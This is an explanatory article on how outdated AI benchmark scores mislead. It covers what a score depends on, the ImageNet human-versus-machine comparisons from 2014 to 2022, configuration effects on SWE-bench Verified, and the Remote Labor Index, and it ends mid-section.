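# Outdated benchmark results in assessments of AI: how old error rates mislead, and how to date and update them

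## What a benchmark score records, and how it goes out of date

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be labelling photographs, answering exam questions or repairing faults in a program. Researchers run a system on the tasks, score its output, and report the share it got right (its accuracy) or the share it got wrong (its error rate), so an accuracy of 55% is the same result as an error rate of 45%.

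A benchmark score describes one system, tested in one way at one time. Writers nevertheless repeat old scores as facts about "AI" long after developers have replaced the systems tested. For example, they have kept citing error rates from 2014 and 2015 on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark, which researchers compared with a human error rate.

### Terms

The vocabulary of the field is not quite settled. The US standards agency NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), speaks of an "evaluation" where most researchers would speak of a benchmark. (The Network brings together nine countries and the European Union. A large language model is a program that has learned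 from great quantities of text to produce text of its own.)

A reader can judge whether an error rate of 45% is good or bad only by comparing it with something, usually a human baseline, which is the measured performance of particular people on the same test or a similar one. The comparison depends on who those people were and what they had to work with. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for developers to state how many people took part, what resources they had, how their test differed from the one the AI took, and, for an "expert" baseline, what they were expert in. Few published baselines include this much detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks that mostly pair images with questions. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test.

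A frontier model is the most capable model publicly available on a given date, so the frontier model of 2024 is no longer one in 2026. Identifying the frontier model requires ranking models across time, which single benchmarks do badly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, explains that bad and extremely bad models both score 0%, good and extremely good models both score 100%, and models now pass quickly through the range between. Two broader measures avoid this problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), also from Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one capability number per model. The time horizon, as the evaluation organisation METR defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the length of task, measured in skilled humans' working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

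Configuration means the settings of a test run, including the wording of the prompt, whether the model reasons at length before it answers, the tools it may use, and the software around it. In tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, researchers call this software the scaffold.

### The five parts of a score

In October 2024 Anthropic released a new version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported an accuracy of 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI ran the same model on the same benchmark 16 times and it averaged 55%, plus or minus 3 points. The measured error rate was therefore 35% or 45%, depending on who ran the test. Epoch attributes the gap to different settings, and adds that nobody can trace the exact cause because testers often do not publish their prompt or their temperature (which controls how random the model's word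 choices are).

To interpret a benchmark score, a reader needs to know at least the system, the configuration, the version of the test, the scoring rule and the date.

A product name alone doesn't identify the system tested, because developers keep changing the model behind the name. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 761 study records from an earlier review of language-model evaluations and found that 210 listed the model only as ChatGPT, with no version specified. Readers of those records cannot tell which model produced the result or how old that model was. Similar names can also mislead readers about size. GPT-4o mini is smaller and weaker than GPT-4o, and both were available at the same time.

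The effect of configuration depends on the kind of test. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI ran one recent reasoning model on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, and its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has so few questions that chance could explain the spread. Agent tests are far more sensitive to configuration. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, changing only the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Anthropic has also noticed that pass rates on agent tests vary with the time of day, probably because of network traffic, but it has not formally measured the effect.

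The version of the test can change while the name stays the same. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested its models o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic ran 489 of them for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for Claude 4, according to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5's stated score of 0.994 on the MATH benchmark comes from MATH-500, a smaller selection of problems, as run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

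Scoring rules can push a model's score below what random guessing would earn. Each question on GPQA Diamond has four options, so guessing at random gets 25% on average, but Epoch AI recorded 15% for Yi-34B-Chat and 13% for open-mistral-7b. Its scoring program gave credit only for answers in the form "Answer: C", and these models often wrote theirs some other way. The 87% error rate for open-mistral-7b therefore partly reflects its formatting and shows very little about its knowledge of science.

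The relevant date for a benchmark score is the day the test was run, which may be long after the model's release and long before publication. Without it, a reader cannot work out which other models existed at the time. The date can also help establish which system was tested. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, points out that a service may pass some requests to a different model under an unchanged label, as Anthropic did when requests to Claude Fable 5 set off its safeguards.

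Five is a minimum, and the shared record format *Every Eval Ever* (2026), described in IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, also has a place for who produced the result. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet figures are a good reason to include it. Public records rarely come close to this standard. Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting a tester would need for a rerun, most often the limit on output length or the temperature. The scores may still be right, but another tester cannot reproduce the conditions behind them.

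### What "AI gets X% wrong" leaves out

Someone who writes that "AI gets 45% of hard science questions wrong" gives the number without any of the five parts. Readers will naturally take "AI" to mean the systems they know, with the tools those systems now have. The result is a class-level claim, a conclusion about "AI" or "language models" in general that rests on tests of particular models.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) shows how this happens with an invented but typical case. A clinical team tests GPT-4o mini with a bare prompt and no reasoning mode, tools or web search. The abstract of its paper concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads the headline and the abstract believes it. Everyone acted reasonably on the information they had, but the claim lost a short qualifier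 about the model and its settings.

Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* summarized an Oxford University study as finding that AI often gave wrong health advice. Citing the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, it added that participants had used only GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. By the time the article appeared, OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2.

### Model age and claim currency

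Iacono distinguishes model age from claim currency, and argues that a study's age alone is the wrong thing to check. Model age is the time between a model's release and the publication of a result about it, counted from the newest model if a study tests several. Claim currency is how far a conclusion still has support after the systems it covers have changed.

Iacono gives two sentences that report the same result. The first, that GPT-4o scored 68% when researchers queried it in September 2024, stays true whatever is released later, because it is about one model in one month. The second, "Large language models achieve 68%", is a present-tense claim about a group whose members keep changing, so a single better model can make it false even though the experiment is still sound.

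A paper's model age stops growing on the day of publication, but its claims can become less current with every later model release. If it was published in May 2026 with GPT-4o as its newest model, its model age will always be two years. Claims in the same paper may also lose their support at very different speeds. The Oxford study's error figures, for example, come from three models that developers have since superseded. But the study traced most of the bad advice to the way people put their questions, and a finding about people may well last longer. Even that finding could go out of date, since a newer model might cope better with a badly put question.

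Results on SWE-bench Verified illustrate how quickly a claim about AI capability can become outdated. OpenAI figures collected by Iacono put GPT-4o at 33.2% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 74.9%. It is still true that GPT-4o failed two-thirds of the tasks in OpenAI's test, but the claim that language models fail two-thirds of them was false by August 2025 at the latest. Iacono warns that the two tests used different prompts, tools and software, so the 41.7-point gap cannot be credited entirely to the newer model. Still, the gap is far larger than any difference Epoch AI got on this benchmark by changing the scaffold.

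None of this justifies discounting old results by a fixed amount per year. Iacono notes that a 500-day-old study may still be the best evidence on the system it tested, while a 20-day-old study may already mislead if it tested an unclear configuration and drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Gabashvili counts how often a newer model was already out when a study appeared, but does not treat this as evidence that the newer model performs better on the task or that the older finding is no longer valid.

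### Three different faults

People call a benchmark figure "outdated" when they mean any of three things, and only one of them is really about age.

Some results were already wrong when researchers measured them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 of the original 350 and removed another 12. When Epoch uses scores from the old version in its capabilities index, it now allows for an error rate of 43% in the main part of the test. At that rate, a flawless mathematician would have scored about 57%. The old scores therefore understated what models could do from the day they came out, regardless of whether developers later released better models.

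Other results, like the 33.2% for GPT-4o, are still correct for the model tested, but they are old and don't measure models that came later.

The remaining fault is to apply a result to systems that nobody tested. If a team tests GPT-4o mini while GPT-4o is available and concludes that language models cannot do the task, the conclusion is unsupported on the day it is published. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), a paper on language models as a tool for social scientists, warns against inferring a general failing from one model, one prompt and one group of settings. It also warns against the opposite error, in which researchers blame every failure on a poor prompt and may spend a great deal of effort on an improvement that never comes. Gringras and Salahshoor built their whole audit around the objection "you didn't test the best model", but they concede that "[d]istance from the frontier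 is not distance from truth." The objection removes the support for a general claim of failure, but it gives no reason to think that the best model would have succeeded.

Each fault needs a different repair. Running a newer model on a faulty test gives a current score that is still wrong, and correcting the test does not bring an old model's result up to date. Overreach is the easiest to fix, since it usually takes only a narrower claim and no new experiment. A single figure can have all three faults. An example would be a weak 2024 model's score on the first version of FrontierMath, quoted in late 2026 to show that AI cannot do advanced mathematics.

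### The question

Suppose an old paper reports two error rates on a test under a given scoring rule, one for a particular system in a stated configuration and one for a particular group of people. What can a writer say about AI today based on those two numbers?

On its own, an old benchmark result comparing an AI system with people supports only a past-tense claim about that system and those people. To conclude that "AI is still worse than people at this", a writer has to assume that today's frontier model, in the configuration people now use, hasn't improved enough on the old system to close the gap. The writer also has to assume that the test and its scoring rule were sound, that the people in the baseline represent people in general, and that they worked under conditions comparable to the machine's. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the others are true, and the old paper can't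 provide evidence for the first.

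## The ImageNet error rate and the claim that machines beat people

ImageNet is a good case to examine because researchers later checked several of the assumptions behind its results. In February 2015 a team at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% on the benchmark and compared it with a human error rate of 5.1%. The human figure came from one man who had practised on 500 photographs. The scoring rule allowed five guesses per photograph.

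### The task and the top-5 rule

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, which its makers sorted into over 20,000 categories with the help of paid online workers. From 2010 researchers ran an annual competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), on a smaller set with 1,000 categories. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe the competition in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and submitted answers for 100,000 test photographs, whose labels the organisers kept secret. The organisers published the labels for another 50,000 photographs, the validation set, so that entrants could check their progress.

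The categories include letter openers, spotlights and restaurants, but also about 120 breeds of dog, so a contestant has to tell apart similar breeds such as the kuvasz and the Great Pyrenees.

Each photograph has one official label, even if it shows several things. A photograph labelled "desk" may also show a screen and a coffee mug, which are ImageNet categories too. A system that answers "screen" has correctly named an object in the photograph, but its answer does not match the label. The organisers therefore let each system give five labels per photograph and counted the photograph as correct if any of them matched. The top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five labels matches. The top-1 error allows only one label and is much higher. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), the Microsoft paper, reported a top-5 error of 5.71% and a top-1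 error of 21.59% for the same network on the same photographs.

### One annotator's 5.1%

The winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014. The 2014 winner was GoogLeNet, a neural network from Google. *Building a deeper understanding of images* (Szegedy, 2014) announced it that September. The organisers wanted a human score to compare with the 6.7%, so Andrej Karpathy, a member of the Stanford lab that ran the competition, took the test and wrote about it in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (2014).

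Karpathy built a web page that showed each photograph next to the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example photographs per category, and he picked five categories for each photograph. Untrained people find this very hard, mostly because they don't know which categories exist. Karpathy practised on 500 validation photographs before he labelled 1,500 test photographs. He averaged about one a minute, or about 25 hours in total, though some dogs, birds and monkeys took several minutes each. On his website, he says that people jokingly call him "the reference human for ImageNet" and that he had to learn a lot about dog breeds for the job.

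Karpathy got 76 of the 1,500 photographs wrong, an error rate of 5.1%. GoogLeNet got 102 of them wrong, or 6.8%. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated that if the two had been equally good, Karpathy would have led by at least this much by chance about 2.2% of the time.

The paper that supplied the human figure of 5.1% also reports results for a second annotator, who practised on only 100 photographs and labelled 258. This person's error rate was 12.0%, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8% on the same photographs. Almost half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the right category in the list.

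The paper also gives an "optimistic" human error rate of 2.4%, which no single person achieved. Both annotators labelled the same 204 photographs, and Russakovsky and colleagues counted a photograph as correct if either annotator got it right. That left five errors, two of them on photographs whose official label was wrong. GoogLeNet's error rate on the same photographs was 4.9%, but it had five guesses per photograph, while the two people had ten between them.

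All of these are estimates from samples. For an error rate $p$ measured on $n$ photographs, the usual approximate 95% range is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For Karpathy, with $p = 0.051$ and $n = 1500$, the formula gives a range of about 4.0% to 6.2%. For the second annotator, with $p = 0.12$ and $n = 258$, it gives about 8% to 16%. The formula is unreliable for the 2.4% estimate, which is based on only five errors, but an exact calculation gives roughly 1% to 6%.

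These ranges account for chance in which photographs were sampled but not for the choice of annotator, which seems to have mattered more, since the two annotators' ranges don't overlap. Two people are too few to estimate how much people in general would vary.

Karpathy could also have done better than his 5.1% error rate. Of his 76 errors, 28 were confusions between similar breeds or species, and 18 occurred because he hadn't thought of the right category. More practice would have helped with both. GoogLeNet confused similar breeds or species only 7 times, but it missed 22 photographs because the object was small or thin, which never caused Karpathy an error. In a 2015 update to his post, Karpathy wrote that people can reduce their error rate with more effort, down to a limit of around 2%.

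### From one annotator to "human-level"

In February 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues reported an error rate of 4.94% and wrote that, as far as they knew, it was the first result to surpass human-level performance on the task. They also put "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in the paper's subtitle. Their error rate was 0.16 percentage points lower than Karpathy's, a difference of two or three photographs in his sample of 1,500. His score had a margin of error of 1.1 points either way, so these results cannot show whether Karpathy or the model was more accurate.

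Combining six networks also helped the machine's score. Kaiming He and colleagues got an error rate of 4.94% that way, but their best single network had an error rate of 5.71% on the validation photographs, so it did not beat Karpathy's score by itself.

He and colleagues were more careful in the body of the paper than in its title. They noted that the human figure came from one well-trained annotator and a sample of 1,500 photographs, and warned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, because machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognize easily. Their own system made no errors in 113 categories but missed 49% of the letter openers.

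Other writers soon dropped the detail about the single annotator. *Batch Normalization* (2015), from the same month, reports an error rate of 4.82% and says that this "exceeds the estimated accuracy of human raters", although only one rater had scored 5.1%. Even the web page that Karpathy built for the experiment attributes the figure to "our best annotators".

The machines' lead over Karpathy became convincing later that year. In December, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a top-5 error of 3.57% for ResNet, again from several networks combined. That result won the 2015 competition. It is below 4.0%, the bottom of Karpathy's range, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of photographs. By February 2016 the record had fallen to 3.08%, according to *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections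 on Learning* (2016). *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error for 2017 as 2.25%, slightly below even the optimistic human estimate. The organisers then ended the classification contest.

The evidence from 2014 and 2015 supports the fairly narrow claim that, by the end of 2015, a combination of neural networks made fewer errors than one trained person when both had five guesses.

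### Other people and another scoring rule

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports the top-5 error rates of five untrained people who used Karpathy's web page. The rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. This was an informal test among the researchers and their friends, and each person stopped when they lost patience. Even so, it suggests that the 2012 winner, AlexNet, was already better at the task than a typical untrained person.

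People with much more training than Karpathy did far better, and researchers tested them on new photographs as well as old ones. The new photographs came from ImageNetV2, a second test set that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They worried that a decade of work on the same test had made its scores misleading, so they built the new one by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it. Larger gains on the old test came with larger gains on the new one, so the progress was real, but the old scores did not carry over to very similar photographs.

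Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, then compared models with five trained people on both sets. They first replaced the top-5 scoring rule, which they thought made some distinctions trivial. ImageNet has exactly five categories of turtle, for example, so a system that can recognise a turtle can list all five. Three of the researchers reviewed the first choices of 72 models on about 40,000 photographs and marked each choice as right or wrong. They found that 18.2% of the ImageNet photographs had more than one correct label. Under their new measure, multi-label accuracy, a person or model gives one answer, which counts as correct if it matches any of the correct labels.

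The five people were all authors of the paper. They trained on a set of 3,000 photographs, did special exercises on groups such as terriers and monkeys, and wrote a 400-page guide to the categories. While taking the test they could look at 100 example photographs per category, where Karpathy had 13. Each of them labelled 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, which took a median of 36 hours. Shankar and colleagues reported these multi-label accuracies:

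| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained people | 91.9% to 97.3% | 91.1% to 96.7% |
| Best model of 2020 | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-50, a smaller ResNet | 84.2% | 75.7% |

The best model of 2020 was about as accurate as the five people on the original ImageNet photographs, but all five beat it on the new ones in ImageNetV2. Each person's accuracy differed by less than one point between the two sets, while the models' accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points. People had a larger advantage on the 590 object categories, where the best person's accuracy was 4% higher than the best model's on ImageNet and 10% higher on ImageNetV2.

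Shankar and colleagues also compared the five people they tested with models from early 2015, when the claims of superhuman accuracy began. The people were 3% to 9% more accurate, which implies that the models were about 88% or 89% accurate. Across the 72 models, accuracy was typically 7.4 points lower under the new measure than under the top-5 rule. The same drop would raise the error rate of He and colleagues' system from 4.94% to about 12%, which is consistent with that estimate.

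The five-guess rule matters so much to the comparison, even though Karpathy had five guesses too, because a network scores all 1,000 categories for every photograph and can always fill its five places with the most likely ones. A person has to remember that a category exists before guessing it. The new result also reflects better preparation, and the study doesn't separate its effect from the rule's.

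The five were an unusual group, so their scores shouldn't be treated as typical of people. Three had also seen the test photographs during the first review, and they waited six months before training to reduce the risk of remembering the answers. The other two had never seen them, and both still scored higher than the best model, though one led by only 0.2 points on the original set.

The choice of human baseline also affects estimates of how quickly AI improved. AI Impacts used Karpathy's score as its measure of a trained human and concluded that machines took three years, from 2012 to 2015, to go from untrained to trained human level. If the five people in Shankar and colleagues' study are the standard, machines took about eight years, reaching trained human level in about 2020. The eight-year figure is rough because the two studies scored answers differently.

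### Label errors and the mistakes that remained

By 2022 the best models were so accurate that faulty labels accounted for a large part of their measured error. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues examined all 676 apparent mistakes that one of the strongest models of that year made on the photographs Shankar and colleagues had relabelled. A panel of five reviewers judged each one and discussed the cases they disagreed on.

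The panel decided in about 44% of cases that the model was right, the photograph was unclear, or the label was faulty. In the example that gives the paper its title, the label was "dough" and the model answered "bagel", but the photograph arguably showed an unbaked bagel. Another photograph showed a yellow car with no obvious taxi markings. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis, and accepted the model's answer of "taxi cab". The review lowered the model's error rate from 3.7% to 2.1%.

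Of the mistakes that wrong labels did not explain, the panel classed about 40% as major, meaning that a person who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong. In one, the model identified pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. From these mistakes the panel made a test of 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong models had made major mistakes. Another strong model, which the panel had not used to choose the photographs, got 42 right.

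Vasudevan and colleagues also used the corrected labels to compare two models from 2022 with the best of the five people Shankar and colleagues had tested. The person scored 97.4%, and the models scored 97.8% and 98.6%. The comparison used 1,000 photographs, so the smaller lead is about four photographs, which could easily be luck, and the larger is about twelve. The person still scored slightly higher than the better model on objects (99.0% against 98.8%) but much lower on animals and other organisms (95.4% against 98.4%). The models' overall lead therefore still came from the categories Karpathy had struggled with.

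Label errors limit what a very low error rate can show, as the faulty problems do in FrontierMath. If 2% of the labels are wrong and a system gives one answer per photograph, it can get below an error rate of about 2% only by reproducing some of the wrong labels. If two systems had error rates of 2.5% and 1.5%, the difference would then be weak evidence of which one recognises objects better.

Faults in ImageNet are much more common than its makers thought. Russakovsky and colleagues found wrong labels on about 5 of the 1,500 photographs in Karpathy's sample, or 0.3%. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes new labels for the photographs in 625 of the 1,000 categories. About 5% of these photographs fit none of ImageNet's categories, so their official labels must be wrong, and about 40% have several correct labels. Part of the gap may come from how Russakovsky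 and colleagues found wrong labels. They were inspecting errors that Karpathy or GoogLeNet had made, so they could easily have missed a wrong label that both had included in their five guesses.

If about 5% of the photographs have no correct label, a system that recognised everything could score at most about 95% under the top-1 rule. Vasudevan and colleagues list a model that scored 91.0% in 2022, so these photographs could account for about half of its errors.

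### Errors in both directions

This table compares the human and machine results. "Any correct label" means the one-guess rule that Shankar and colleagues introduced.

| People tested | Scoring rule | Human error | Machine error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, 2014 | Top-5 | 5.1% | 6.8% (GoogLeNet, 2014); 3.57% (ResNet, 2015) |
| Second annotator, 2014 | Top-5 | 12.0% | 5.8% (GoogLeNet, 2014) |
| Five untrained people, 2020 | Top-5 | 11% to 26% | 16.4% (AlexNet, 2012) |
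| Five trained people, 2020 | Any correct label | 2.7% to 8.1% | About 12% (early 2015); 4.5% (2020) |
| Best of those five, relabelled in 2022 | Any correct label | 2.6% | 1.4% (2022) |

Someone who writes in 2026 that AI gets 3.57% of images wrong and people get 5.1% wrong would understate how accurate current machines are. The winning top-5 error had fallen to 2.25% by 2017. Under the one-guess rule, the error of the leading models fell from about 12% in early 2015 to 1.4% in 2022.

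The claim that machines beat people at ImageNet in 2015 overstates how well the machines did, at least if "people" means people who have learned the task properly. With one guess per image, all five of Shankar and colleagues' participants would have beaten the models of early 2015. Models only caught up with the best of the participants around 2020.

Updating only the machine figure doesn't solve this. A writer who puts 2.25% next to the old 5.1% gives the machines a lead of almost three points. In the 2022 comparison, which used corrected labels, the better model led the best of the trained people by 1.2 points.

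### The figures in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use ImageNet, but they have largely moved from the top-5 rule back to top-1 accuracy, which *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) calls the most widely reported measure in visual recognition. This makes it harder to find a newer figure that is directly comparable to the 3.57% top-5 error of 2015, and a reader who compares that figure with a current top-1 error may conclude that machines have become worse.

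Much of the recent work on the benchmark concerns its labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* describes a large effort to label the validation photographs accurately and completely, with annotators helped by predictions from AI models. The paper warns that label errors can make model rankings unstable and so affect which models people choose.

Harder versions of the test also contain wrong labels. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of photographs chosen partly because an earlier model failed on them. This method is likely to select photographs with wrong labels, since a model that recognises the object correctly will seem to have failed. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that in the part of the collection taken from ImageNet, about half of the five best models' errors are on photographs with wrong or questionable labels.

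The old human score still appears without its date. *Introduction to Computer Vision* gives a year for each machine result, from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, but says in the present tense that a trained human has an error rate of about 5%, without mentioning that this figure comes from a single annotator in 2014. It also names ResNet as the first system to beat that figure, although He and colleagues had claimed this ten months earlier with a different network. Given the sampling error in Karpathy's score, ResNet may be the better candidate.

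*Eval Factsheets* (2025) proposes a standard form for documenting AI evaluations and includes a completed example for ImageNet. According to the form, human performance "establishes ceiling: 94.9% top-5 accuracy". This figure is Karpathy's 5.1% error rate expressed as accuracy. He and his colleagues explained when they published it that it was not a ceiling for people, and machines had passed it ten years before the form appeared. The form is dated 2009, the year of ImageNet's release, but Karpathy took the test five years later.

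## What changes between an old test and today

An ImageNet score from 2015 is out of date because both the systems and the test have changed. With language models, readers also need to check which model was tested and how. Developers offer models in several strengths, and testers don't always pick the strongest. The score also depends heavily on the settings and tools the tester provides.

### The components of the gap

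Gringras and Salahshoor divide the gap between a tested system and the best one available into three parts: temporal lag, tier lag and configuration underspecification.

Gringras and Salahshoor define temporal lag as the time between the release of the tested model and the release of the model that was at the frontier on the day of the test.

Tier lag occurs when testers use a model even though a stronger one from the same family is already available, for example Claude 3 Sonnet instead of Claude 3 Opus, or Gemini 1.5 Flash instead of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gringras and Salahshoor count this as tier lag only if the two models came out within 90 days of each other, which excludes later successors. Tier lag can't be detected from release dates alone. Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus on the same day, so someone who tested Sonnet that week used a new model but not the strongest in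 its family.

Configuration underspecification covers two problems with a test's settings, such as reasoning mode, tools and scaffold. The settings may be weak, which lowers the score, or unreported, so that readers can't tell whether they lowered it. Gringras and Salahshoor can only check what a paper discloses, so a paper with a well-configured test and a poor methods section looks bad by this measure. Settings can matter a great deal, though. They cite a 2024 finding by METR that configuration made a much larger difference than model version on certain agent tasks, and Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), who found that the ranking of models on mathematical reasoning could change with the prompt format or even the hardware.

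The test itself can also change. Its makers may correct the answer key, release a new version or switch to a different grader, and any of these can change a score even if the model and settings stay the same.

Gringras and Salahshoor don't combine their components into one number, and there is a good reason to keep them apart. Write $S(m, c, t)$ for the score of model $m$ in configuration $c$ on version $t$ of a test, with 0 for the old result and 1 for the new one. The total change is then

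$$
\begin{aligned}
S(m_1,c_1,t_1)-S(m_0,c_0,t_0) ={}& \big[S(m_1,c_0,t_0)-S(m_0,c_0,t_0)\big] \\
&+\big[S(m_1,c_1,t_0)-S(m_1,c_0,t_0)\big] \\
&+\big[S(m_1,c_1,t_1)-S(m_1,c_1,t_0)\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The three brackets are the effects of the model, the configuration and the test. A tester could split the first bracket again by also running the stronger sibling of the old model. To fill in the brackets, testers have to run the new model on the old test twice, first in the old configuration and then in the new one. They seldom do either. The size of each effect also depends on the order of the changes, since a tool that is useless to a weak model may help a strong one a lot. Some of the runs are impossible. GPT-4o has no reasoning mode, for example, so nobody can measure the effect of switching it on.

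Gringras and Salahshoor define temporal and tier lag only up to the day of the test, so anyone reading the result later also has to account for everything developers have released since. In their example, researchers test a second-tier model in 2024 without reasoning or tools, and someone cites the result in 2026. People using 2026 products are then reading about roughly what a 2023 product could do.

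A newer configuration can perform worse than an older one. Anthropic temporarily made its model Claude Fable 5 unavailable in 2026, then restored access with an added classifier that flags prompts that may involve cybersecurity. If the classifier blocks a prompt, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In *Fable 5 is back*, the testing company Mercor reports that the re-released model scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, Mercor's own software benchmark, about 10 points less than in June. Scores on professional-services tasks hardly changed.

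Testers also had to decide how to count the blocked prompts. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, anyone who tested Fable 5 through Anthropic's API got a refusal when the classifier flagged a prompt, and could either score it as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. Two careful testers could therefore publish different scores for the same model in the same month.

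### From 80.8% to 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified

To show how several weaknesses can add up, Gringras and Salahshoor work through an example on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They start from a public score of 80.8%, an average over 25 trials, for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting. They then apply nine downgrades, such as less reasoning, a cheaper model and a simpler scaffold. Each downgrade $k$ keeps a fraction $G_k$ of the score, and they multiply the fractions:

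$$80.8\% \times \prod_{k=1}^{9} G_k \approx 80.8\% \times 0.123 \approx 9.9\%$$

Small losses compound over several steps. If each of nine steps keeps 95% of the score, 63% of it remains at the end, and if each keeps 90%, only 39% remains.

The following table shows the steps, with a running score calculated from the rounded fractions.

| Step | Fraction kept | Model change in the same step | Score after the step |
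|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.90 | Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4 | 72.7% |
| Tier | 0.88 | Claude Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.0% |
| Scaffold | 0.53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.9% |
| Tools | 0.69 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o | 23.4% |
| Five further steps | About 0.42 together | None | 9.9% |

Only the first three steps, which take the score down to about 34%, rest on measurements from this benchmark. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated the other six from the closest public comparisons they could find. They call the 9.9% endpoint "stylised", and nobody has got that score by running a system in this configuration.

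Even the three measured steps don't isolate the settings they are named after, because each also changes the model. The scaffold step has the largest loss, about 30 points, but it also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Epoch AI changed only the scaffold on this benchmark, the largest difference it found was 15%. Epoch's models were newer and may have depended less on their scaffold, but much of the 30-point loss probably comes from the older model.

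The running score for GPT-4o also shows how uncertain these values are. It is about 23% after the fourth step, but OpenAI reported 33.2% on the benchmark. The fourth step's ratio comes from comparing two companies' models in the same scaffold, SWE-agent, whereas OpenAI used different software.

The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent, which Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge is a simplification. Suppose a model solves 100 tasks, but would fail 30 of them without tools and 20 without reasoning. Multiplying the fractions predicts that it would solve 56 without either. But if the 20 tasks are all among the 30, it would still solve 70. The prediction can also be too high, because the model may be able to solve some tasks with either tools or reasoning, and would fail these only when it has neither.

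The example shows that a low score and a high score on one benchmark can both be accurate, because the test conditions were so different. It can't serve as a correction factor, though. Dividing an old score of 20% by 0.123 to estimate what AI can do today would give an impossible 163%.

### The Remote Labor Index, 2025 to 2026

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do paid freelance work. In October 2025 *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The failure rate therefore fell from 97.5% to 58.7% in just over a year.

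Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* has 240 projects from professionals on the freelance platform Upwork, including animations, architectural plans and data analysis. It gives the median working time for a professional as 11.5 hours. Three human reviewers compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

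A score of 2.5% is six projects out of 240, and 41.3% is 99. The 95% confidence intervals are about 1% to 5% and 35% to 48%, so luck in the choice of projects cannot explain the difference.

The setup changed along with the models. In the original test, an agent called Manus scored highest. Agents had a budget of $30 per project and worked either through a command line or by using a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. They also had tools for generating images, speech and video.

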